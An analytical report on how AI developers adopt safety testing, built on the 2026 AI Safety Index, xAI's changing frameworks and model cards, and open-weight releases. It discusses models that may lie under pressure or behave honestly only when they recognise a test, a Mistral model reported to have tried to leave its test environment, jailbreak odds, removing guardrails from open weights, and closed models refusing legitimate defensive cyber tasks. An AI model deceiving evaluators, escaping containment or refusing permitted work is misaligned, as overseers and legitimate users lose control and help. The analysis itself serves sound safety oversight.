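The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies ran on their leading models, not their promises. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. The next table summarizes the institute's findings about them.

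| Practice for the leading model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological and chemical dangers | All three | Yes | Yes | No results reported |
| Tests for cyberattack ability as a risk | All three | Yes | Yes | No results reported |
| Tests for automating AI research | All three | Yes | No results reported | No results reported |
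| Testing by outsiders before release | All three | Yes | Not specified | None reported |
| Controlled trial of human uplift | None | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | None | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Meta has come closest to the established developers' practice. Its tests showed that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Meta then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model. OpenAI or Anthropic would have taken the same steps. Meta also hired Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which all tested GPT-5.5 too. Specialist testers who work for several developers are a likely route for a practice to spread, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional pressure. Meta did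 better than OpenAI on timing, because its outside tests finished before staff began using the model widely, while OpenAI's finished afterwards.

Meta, however, had money, an old research laboratory and years of contact with regulators. xAI is a better example of a new company, and it adopted about half of the tests. There is even less evidence of adoption by Mistral and DeepSeek, because neither reported any dangerous-capability evaluation of the model in question.

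Z.ai ran the same test as an established developer without adopting the practice of using it to assess risk. The test, CyberGym, asks a model to find security holes in real open-source software. Anthropic used it to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.7 posed a greater cyber risk than earlier models. Z.ai presented GLM-5's score of 43.2% as evidence of what the model could do for customers. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release.

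A developer with "no results reported" may still have run tests. The institute relies mainly on public information, and it admits that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. If a Chinese or French developer tested for biological dangers and kept the results private, outsiders could not know about the tests, and other companies could not learn from the results.

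The last two rows of the table show that none of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of human uplift on the model the institute examined, and none had independent experts check its evaluations. Anthropic had run uplift trials on its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5. So a newcomer that copied what the established developers did in early 2026 would have left out one of the most informative tests in the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment on the institute's grading scale, where a C means partial evaluations with little outside input.

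### Do younger companies get lower grades?

Seven reviewers graded the companies, each in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards and could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains into a score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table compares the results with those that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025. The founding years listed for Google DeepMind and Alibaba are those of DeepMind and Alibaba's cloud division.

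| Company | Founded | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score and grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | D+ | F |
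| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | D | F |
| xAI | 2023 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | D | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F |

(The index's own text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score of 2.28.)

The three companies founded in 2023, each from a different continent, hold the last three places. A random order would put them there one time in 84. But the next youngest company is in first place.

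A rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 when two orderings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they have no consistent relation. Rank the nine companies from oldest to youngest, letting the three founded in 2023 share rank 8, and rank them again from lowest score to highest. The average rank is 5 on both lists. For each company, subtract 5 from both of its ranks and multiply the two results. The products add up to −31. Dividing by the spread of the two lists gives

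−31 ÷ √(58 × 60) ≈ −0.53

where 58 and 60 are the sums of the squared distances from 5. Younger companies tend to score lower, but with plenty of exceptions. Leaving out Anthropic and ranking the other eight afresh gives −28 ÷ √(40 × 42), or about −0.68.

Both correlations depend somewhat on the choice of founding dates. If Meta's date is 2013, when it opened its AI laboratory, they become −0.51 and −0.66. If Alibaba's date is 2023, when it released its first Qwen model, the correlation for all nine companies strengthens to −0.71. With so few companies, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so most of these results could be due to chance.

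The December grades are a stronger reason for doubt. The same calculation for the eight companies graded then gives +0.23, meaning that younger companies did slightly better, compared with −0.35 for the same eight in July. The difference comes from changes in the companies' grades, which moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and Meta from sixth to fourth. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so small changes in a few grades could reorder the lower half of the list.

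The gap between the established developers and everyone else is much steadier. Google DeepMind, the lowest-graded of the three established developers, was 0.91 points ahead of the next company in December and 0.69 ahead in July. The three developers' grades changed by less than a tenth of a point between editions, while xAI's and DeepSeek's each fell by more than half a point. Whether a company was among those that wrote the first frameworks predicts its grade far better than its age does.

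Some of the decline among the others may come from changes in the index. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on how companies respond to safety incidents and one on military use. It also graded newer models. DeepSeek had published no framework at either date, but its grade for risk assessment fell from D to F.

### How far to trust the grades

Only Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they hold the last four places. The survey gives reviewers evidence they cannot find elsewhere, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered for earlier editions, so part of its fall in 2026 could come from not answering instead of from worse practice. Weak practice may also make companies less likely to answer, since a company with little to report has less reason to fill in 35 questions. Answering did not always help, as Z.ai confirmed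 in its response that it had commissioned no outside tests.

Many of the indicators also describe established developers' existing practices. One is whether a company has published a detailed specification of how its models should behave, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Another tracks reports to a G7 scheme, and the institute notes beside the blanks for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai that they are not based in a G7 country. Chinese law requires developers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments before release and label AI-generated content, but China has no binding national rule on the catastrophic risks that Western frameworks cover. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. A company that managed risk carefully under a different system could still lose marks because its practices differed from Anthropic's.

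This bias cannot fully explain the established developers' lead. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from older industries, and Anthropic and OpenAI still came out well ahead, although Google DeepMind did not. The two sets of results aren't fully independent, because the institute based its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's.

The index also allows a rough comparison between how closely companies resemble the established developers and how safe they are. Its domain for current harms covers models' scores on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards resist attack and the damage companies' products have reportedly done. Z.ai and Alibaba, which failed risk assessment and have no frameworks, each got a C- in this domain. Meta, which had copied much more of the established developers' testing, got a D-. Reviewers marked it down for its record on children's safety, including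 a jury finding of $375 million. The grades for risk assessment and current harms can easily differ, since testing for biological weapons does not protect a teenager talking to a chatbot. They agree at the extremes. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms and shares the top grade for risk assessment, and Mistral has an F in both.

Even a larger gap between old and new companies would be hard to attribute to age. The three companies founded in 2023 are also smaller than Google, Meta or Alibaba. DeepSeek and Mistral publish their models' weights, and DeepSeek works under Chinese law. Nine companies are too few to hold all these differences constant, but a few comparisons within a country help. Alibaba's cloud division is ten years older than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. DeepSeek is four years younger than Z.ai and scores 0.41 lower. Anthropic and xAI both began as independent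 American start-ups, two years apart, but their scores now differ by 2.01 points, which two years of extra experience can hardly explain.

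## What did xAI copy, and what did it do differently?

Outsiders can follow xAI's practices more closely than those of other newcomers. Between February 2025 and June 2026, xAI published a draft safety framework and three finished versions, and it has published model cards since August 2025. The dates and wording of these documents help separate what xAI copied from other developers, what it wrote for regulators and what it came up with itself.

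### A pledge, a draft and Grok 4

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it began training its first model, Grok 1, that August, according to a disclosure attached to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). In July 2023, several leading developers promised the White House they would publish reports on their most powerful models. xAI did not publicly join them, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). It did sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

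In February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, xAI published a draft safety framework that it had not yet put into effect. It promised an updated version within three months but took six, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* from AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman. xAI left the draft's example thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations out of the updated version. By then its newest model, Grok 4, was scoring well above the draft's example thresholds for cyberattacks, though AI Lab Watch found it unclear whether those thresholds had applied before or after safeguards.

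xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Shortly before, an earlier Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI later apologised. Grok 4 soon had related faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

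Researchers at two established developers publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. He complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous-capability evaluations, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices. He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with safety reporting, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results.

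xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results, so nobody outside could check. Barak and Marks worked for competitors, as Barak himself pointed out, but their complaint was easy to verify, because there was no card. It was also a clear case of the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

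### A limit on lying

More than a month later, on August 20, xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4, and its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Parts of the framework came from other organisations. xAI tested for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, using a method that Anthropic introduced. SecureBio, RAND and two other bodies helped xAI identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. One of xAI's biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, came from a team that included Hendrycks.

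The framework's main limits differed from the established developers'. xAI set two numerical conditions on how a model behaves, whereas OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its apparent beliefs under pressure. In AI Lab Watch's example, the tester tells the model that it works in marketing for the San Diego Zoo and must attract visitors. A tourist then asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question neutrally, without the marketing role. MASK counts a lie if the model tells the tourist yes but answers the neutral question with no. It doesn't count a lie if the model says yes both times, because the model is then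 wrong but not dishonest.

A model can stay within a limit of 1 in 2 and still rarely tell the truth, because evasions don't count as lies. For example, a model that lied 49 times out of 100, evaded 41 times and told the truth 10 times would pass. On this test, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and mostly evaded the question or had no clear belief in the remaining 23%.

AI Lab Watch's more serious objection was that MASK, which xAI used to judge the risk of losing control of a model, measures the wrong thing. MASK tests whether a model lies when instructed to support a conclusion. A model with dangerous goals of its own might behave honestly in tests so that the company would release it, and no simple benchmark could distinguish it from a safe one. xAI had acknowledged part of this problem in the framework, warning that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.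 The objection is convincing about loss of control, although a low rate of lying would still matter to ordinary users.

AI Lab Watch thought the limit on restricted questions was closer to the mark, but still too weak. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions, which meets the condition. Someone who words the same question in 20 ways, with an independent 4% chance each time, gets at least one answer with a probability of

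1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup> ≈ 56%

In practice the attempts are not independent. A user who finds one reliable jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) can use it every time, and an average over a fixed list of questions would barely reflect it. AI Lab Watch also tested Grok 4 after xAI had published its account of the model's safeguards, and found that it still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. About a week later, the model refused the same request.

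xAI also edited the model card without saying so. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with tests of Grok 4. According to the card, the institute found that the model without safeguards might plausibly help a non-expert to make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might. Within two days xAI deleted every mention of the institute and left the card's date unchanged.

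### The first breach

The next model failed the honesty condition, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, as a note added to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 26, six days after the framework. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the results were no serious concern because the model was meant for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. But xAI acknowledged in the same card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model.

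xAI did not say that it had broken its framework, and it could have argued that it hadn't. Under the section on deployment, the company would "balance various factors", and for some kinds of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had found. If that passage covered Grok Code Fast 1, the limit had never been binding. If it did not, xAI broke its own rule within a week.

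The Information reported the breach at the end of September, just after California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. Stein-Perlman told the outlet that xAI was trying to violate its policy "quietly". That is only partly fair, since he could not have detected the breach if xAI had not published both a numerical limit and the result that exceeded it.

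### How the framework changed

xAI rewrote the framework twice in the following year.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | Below 1 in 2 | No limit, and no mention of MASK |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Below 1 in 20 | Below 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figures |
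| Release decision | Balance various factors, since benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark finds | The same, plus a review of test results and safeguards before release | Proceed only if the company judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable |
| Use inside the company | No review before use | Review risks such as evading oversight before extensive use | Assess risk throughout development and use |
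| Security | Enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | The same claim, plus encryption, access controls and monitoring | A written goal naming the attackers to defend against, including state-sponsored ones |

In the December version, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI declared that it complied with the law. xAI took its new definition of a catastrophe from the law and left most of the rest unchanged. A footnote and a page number from the August document appear in the middle of a sentence about biology tests, so the company seems to have pasted in the old text in a hurry. It also kept the 1-in-2 limit on MASK, three months after The Information had reported the breach.

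xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, is a much more thorough revision. xAI organised it around the four risk areas in the EU's Code of Practice: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also dropped the passage about benefits outweighing risks and made acceptable risk a condition of public release.

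In it, xAI still refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but no longer gives any numerical values for them. As written, the new rule is stricter than the old one, but outsiders would find a breach much harder to prove. Anyone could see that 71.9% exceeded the old 50% threshold, whereas only xAI can say whether it has judged a risk acceptable. xAI may have given its figures to the EU's AI Office, which would allow the regulator to check compliance.

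xAI kept both numerical limits in the version of its policy it wrote for SB 53, which counts against the idea that it later removed them for fear of penalties under that law. A company that must follow its own policy does have a reason to promise less, but xAI's models would probably have met the old limit on restricted questions anyway. In tests the following month, the next model, Grok 4.5, correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it answered at most about 1 in 30. Comparing this result with the old limit assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones.

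The security section did improve. On the day xAI first claimed it could stop a motivated thief, news broke that it had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, according to AI Lab Watch. The following week Musk said an engineer had taken all of the company's code. AI Lab Watch had suggested that xAI support its claim with an outside audit. In June 2026 xAI cited a US government security standard and SOC 2 Type II, a common form of outside audit, and no longer claimed that its defences were sufficient against any particular attacker.

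### Testing in public

One of xAI's practices is largely its own. Grok answers people in public on X, and in its 2025 frameworks xAI described this as a safety measure because staff could watch the replies and respond quickly to problems. Researchers needed no special access to discover the MechaHitler posts, whereas a private chatbot's failures can stay hidden for months. But public replies may already have harmed people by the time anyone notices a problem.

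That happened at the start of 2026, when Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block some requests by country. According to *It's not over, Europe's regulators tell X*, the change covered only requests that users posted publicly to Grok, not those made to the separate Grok assistant inside X. Regulators in the EU and the UK continued to pursue the matter. On January 22, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the app, the website and the account on X, and criticises poor age checks and failing moderation.

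xAI had published its December framework only weeks earlier, and full compliance with it would not have prevented the episode. The framework focused on disasters that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cost a billion dollars. The established developers' frameworks are also about severe risks, so copying them more faithfully would have made little difference. Ordinary product testing, with staff trying to misuse the image tool before launch, would have been much more useful.

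### Model cards after the merger

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the combined company listed its shares in June. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), though its model cards use both names.

xAI continued to publish model cards under its new owner. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April 7, includes a test for harmful manipulation. The December framework did not list manipulation as a risk, so xAI was running this test nearly three months before it added the risk to its framework, the reverse of what decoupling would predict.

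Grok 4.5 came out on July 8 without a model card, as Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later, July 14. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day that model was released. The next day, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described Grok 4.6 as the second release in a row without a card. Forkast was wrong about Grok 4.5, whose card was a month old, and so probably about Grok 4.6 as well, although xAI may have put the Grok 4.6 card online slightly after the date printed on it. Grok 4.7 followed on September 21, according to Deutscher (2026) in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, from Cursor, the maker of a coding tool that works with xAI, refers readers to an official model card with safeguard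 evaluations.

Readers learn much more from these cards than they would if xAI published nothing, but xAI wrote them largely to sell the models. It says their main purpose is to show where the models are most useful. In the Grok 4.6 card, results for programming, office work, engineering, AI research and search fill 21 pages, and safety results fill 11. xAI now measures how well its models speed up AI research. The established developers treat this ability as a possible danger, but xAI presents its results as a benefit to customers, much as Z.ai did with its cyberattack test.

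xAI also advertises its refusal to copy one of Anthropic's safeguards. In the Grok 4.5 card it promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Its charts label Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "with fallback", because a weaker model takes over some sensitive requests. This is a deliberate departure from the established developers, and xAI expects some customers to prefer it.

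The honesty test has also changed. xAI reported dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on a modified version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for the change, since role-play can involve false statements without deceiving anyone, but it means these scores can't be compared with Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9%. The score was once a condition of release, but xAI called the Grok 4.5 result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which makes it only one piece of evidence in the decision.

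xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the biology safety thresholds in its framework. The June framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so readers can't check the claim. The result also seems inconsistent with the Grok 4 card from a year earlier, in which xAI treated a less capable model as dangerous enough in biology and chemistry to need safeguards. The standard may have changed, because the newer cards refer to limited help for trained people, while the UK institute's finding was about non-experts.

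Other parts of xAI's record are better. On its own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests, compared with 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though outsiders cannot inspect the test. Unnamed outside evaluators tested a version of Grok 4.6 without the usual restrictions and confirmed xAI's findings about its cyber abilities. xAI has also become more open about corrections. Its first Grok 4.5 card gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a hacking test because the model had refused to take part. The revised card of July 20 replaced the zero with Anthropic's own figure, 78.1%. When xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card in August, it listed the changes at the front, which it had not done when it removed the UK institute a year earlier.

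### Critics, deadlines and releases

The dates suggest that these steps had different causes. xAI's February 2025 draft followed the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The December 2025 framework followed California's law, and the June 2026 version followed the EU's Code, about a month before the EU was due to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

Peer criticism is the most likely reason xAI published its first model card, since it had published none for earlier models and released this one within weeks of the criticism. Other pressures may also have contributed, as the updated framework was already three months late and the EU's first duties for general-purpose models had begun on August 2. xAI continued the practice with its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, before SB 53 applied. The critics had less influence on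 what xAI promised. AI Lab Watch ridiculed the MASK limit in 2025, but xAI kept it unchanged until it adopted the EU's structure.

Most of the changes to xAI's products came after release. Grok 4 began refusing the sarin request after AI Lab Watch tested it, and X restricted image editing after a public outcry. Grok 4.5 is the only model whose launch a law appears to have changed in advance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unavailable in the EU on July 8, and CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that xAI expected to offer it there in mid-July.

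cloudmagazin (2026) attributed the delay to the AI Act but noted that xAI had given no detailed reason. Such delays had become rare. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The obstacle, whatever it was, did not last long, because Grok 4.6 reached the EU market on its release date, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). In that document, which EU law requires, xAI also stated that it had not signed the Code's copyright commitments. It had adopted the Code's approach to safety without accepting the whole Code.

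Musk has held back a model because it was not good enough. In November 2026 he said that Grok 4.8 still needed refinement and would go to a limited group first, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. No safety test is publicly known to have delayed an xAI model. The company put Grok Code Fast 1 on sale even though the model exceeded xAI's published limit by almost 22 percentage points.

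## Do developers that publish their model weights follow a different practice?

xAI could repair Grok after release because it ran the model itself. A company that has published its model's weights cannot do this for copies that other people have already downloaded. Nor can it see how they use those copies, close their accounts or withdraw the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral all publish the weights of leading models, and Alibaba became known for doing so.

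### What a download takes away

Established developers combine safeguards because none is reliable alone, an approach that an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. According to the same update, sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds with a probability of

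1 − 0.5<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 6.7%

If a company closes an account after three attempts, an attacker would have a 19% chance of success. Someone with a downloaded copy could make fifty attempts unseen and have a 97% chance. Bans help less than this comparison suggests, because banned users can open new accounts. Downloaders may not even need to trick the model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that users can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a dangerous release irreversible.

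Meta released Muse Spark after adding safeguards that lowered its risk. Such safeguards would do little for a model with open weights, because users can undo them. A company deciding whether to release open weights should therefore assume that the model will pose roughly the risk that testers find with safeguards off.

Testing before release and filtering dangerous material out of the training data therefore matter more. A company can also offer the model through its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights, which gives it a last chance to find problems.

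### What Chinese rules and pledges cover

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 require a company whose public AI service could influence opinion to register its model and pass a government security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists what the company must show, including that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A recommended standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific tests. It covers 31 categories of risk and every stage from collecting training data to monitoring the finished service.

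American developers faced no such compulsory check in 2023. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Chinese check mainly addresses harmful content and ordinary security. A model could avoid every forbidden political topic and still help someone break into a power station's network. The check also applies to the service the company runs, not to a copy that someone abroad runs after downloading the weights.

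Chinese authorities have begun to address more severe risks. The government's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models as risks. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model.

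In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before releasing them, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which adds a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is less explicit than OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology.

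Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. Under the framework, a developer adds protection and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework recommends testing for this with two published sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

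These lines work much like the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use. So China does have a second tradition, but it concerns content control, and the state does the examining. The most detailed Chinese framework for catastrophic risks follows the established developers' method, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published their own frameworks by June 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frameworks for catastrophic risks compulsory.

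### Five companies and their newest models

Tom's Hardware ranked models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral among the strongest open models in October 2026 (*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The table shows how these four companies and Alibaba differ.

| Company | Leading model in late 2026 | Public evidence of testing for severe risks | Pledges |
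|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, open | None by June 2026 | Chinese commitments |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, open | A cyberattack score for GLM-5, presented as a selling point | Seoul commitments |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, closed | None by June 2026 | Chinese commitments |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open | Cyberattack scores with and without filtered training data | An aim not to extend the frontier of cyberattack ability |
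| Mistral | Large 4, open | Cyberattack scores, and testing by outside partners | Seoul commitments, EU Code of Practice |

According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability but kept the results private. That would be the reverse of decoupling, since DeepSeek would be doing the work without the document. Keeping results private is a bigger problem when the weights are open, because anyone who runs a copy has to protect it and needs to know what the tests found.

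According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that it had worked with CAICT on "general safety issues". It had also given outside evaluators a version of a model without refusal training or filters. That is the right version to test if the weights will be public, but Z.ai did not commission such tests for GLM-5.

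The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba's Qwen team and security team share responsibility for safety. Alibaba kept its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed, so it can still monitor and withdraw it. Its motive may have been commercial, since customers can only run a closed model through Alibaba.

Moonshot has tried to make the model itself less dangerous. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it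 could still do most of the tasks and outperformed its predecessor.

The filter may have been applied too late to do more. According to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training the earlier Kimi K3 further. Filtering the data for that later training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

ITHome also reproduces Moonshot's scores for competitors, including 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same hacking test. The filter therefore lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of its open rival to below it. Moonshot met its aim, at least by this measure. But the aim depends on what other developers have released, as does the market comparison that the Frontier Model Forum warned could let risk rise gradually. Because DeepSeek's model is already public, Moonshot could publish a model that scored 85% and still meet its aim.

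A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find software flaws. Moonshot must have filtered its data before that proposal, though it may have expected such rules.

Mistral has changed its testing since Large 3, for which it reported no dangerous-capability evaluation. It opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, with monitoring and automatic blocking of malicious requests. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that a private service would give cybersecurity firms and state authorities deeper access before Mistral released the weights. These partners worked with a less restricted version, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond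 its test environment but the company had prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*.

Mistral was still training the model when it opened the preview and expected the final weights to score higher, so the partners may have tested a weaker model than the one it published. The company had also set a release date of October 27 before the partners finished testing. The weights appeared on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. On the day it introduced K3.1 Pro, Moonshot likewise promised to release the weights by November 4. A company can still delay a release if testers find something alarming, but doing so is more embarrassing once it has announced a date.

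### The case for a different practice

Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told AFP that the index was not suited to its approach, NDTV reported. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator covers whether companies protect their safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users), which no developer can reliably prevent once it has published the weights. But a company that publishes its weights can still test for biological dangers, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

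Mistral's cybersecurity argument for open models is better. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, and closed models tend to refuse that work. Co-founder Guillaume Lample told Journal du Net that some customers had limited or no access to closed models and could not use them to defend themselves. A company can also lose access to a closed model during an attack. Stock argued that this is much less likely with an open model because copies exist all over the internet.

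When Hugging Face used American frontier models to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, it ran into the models' guardrails, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It used Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 instead. Tom's Hardware reported a similar pattern on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a benchmark in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then repairs it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, after declining some tasks.

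An attacker can use the same abilities. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away. OpenAI can limit GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders. Open weights therefore give the most help to people and organisations OpenAI would not approve, including criminals but also small or foreign organisations with good reasons for wanting access. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that defenders have a "short window" before today's frontier cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Wide access will reduce harm only if defenders use that time to fix systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

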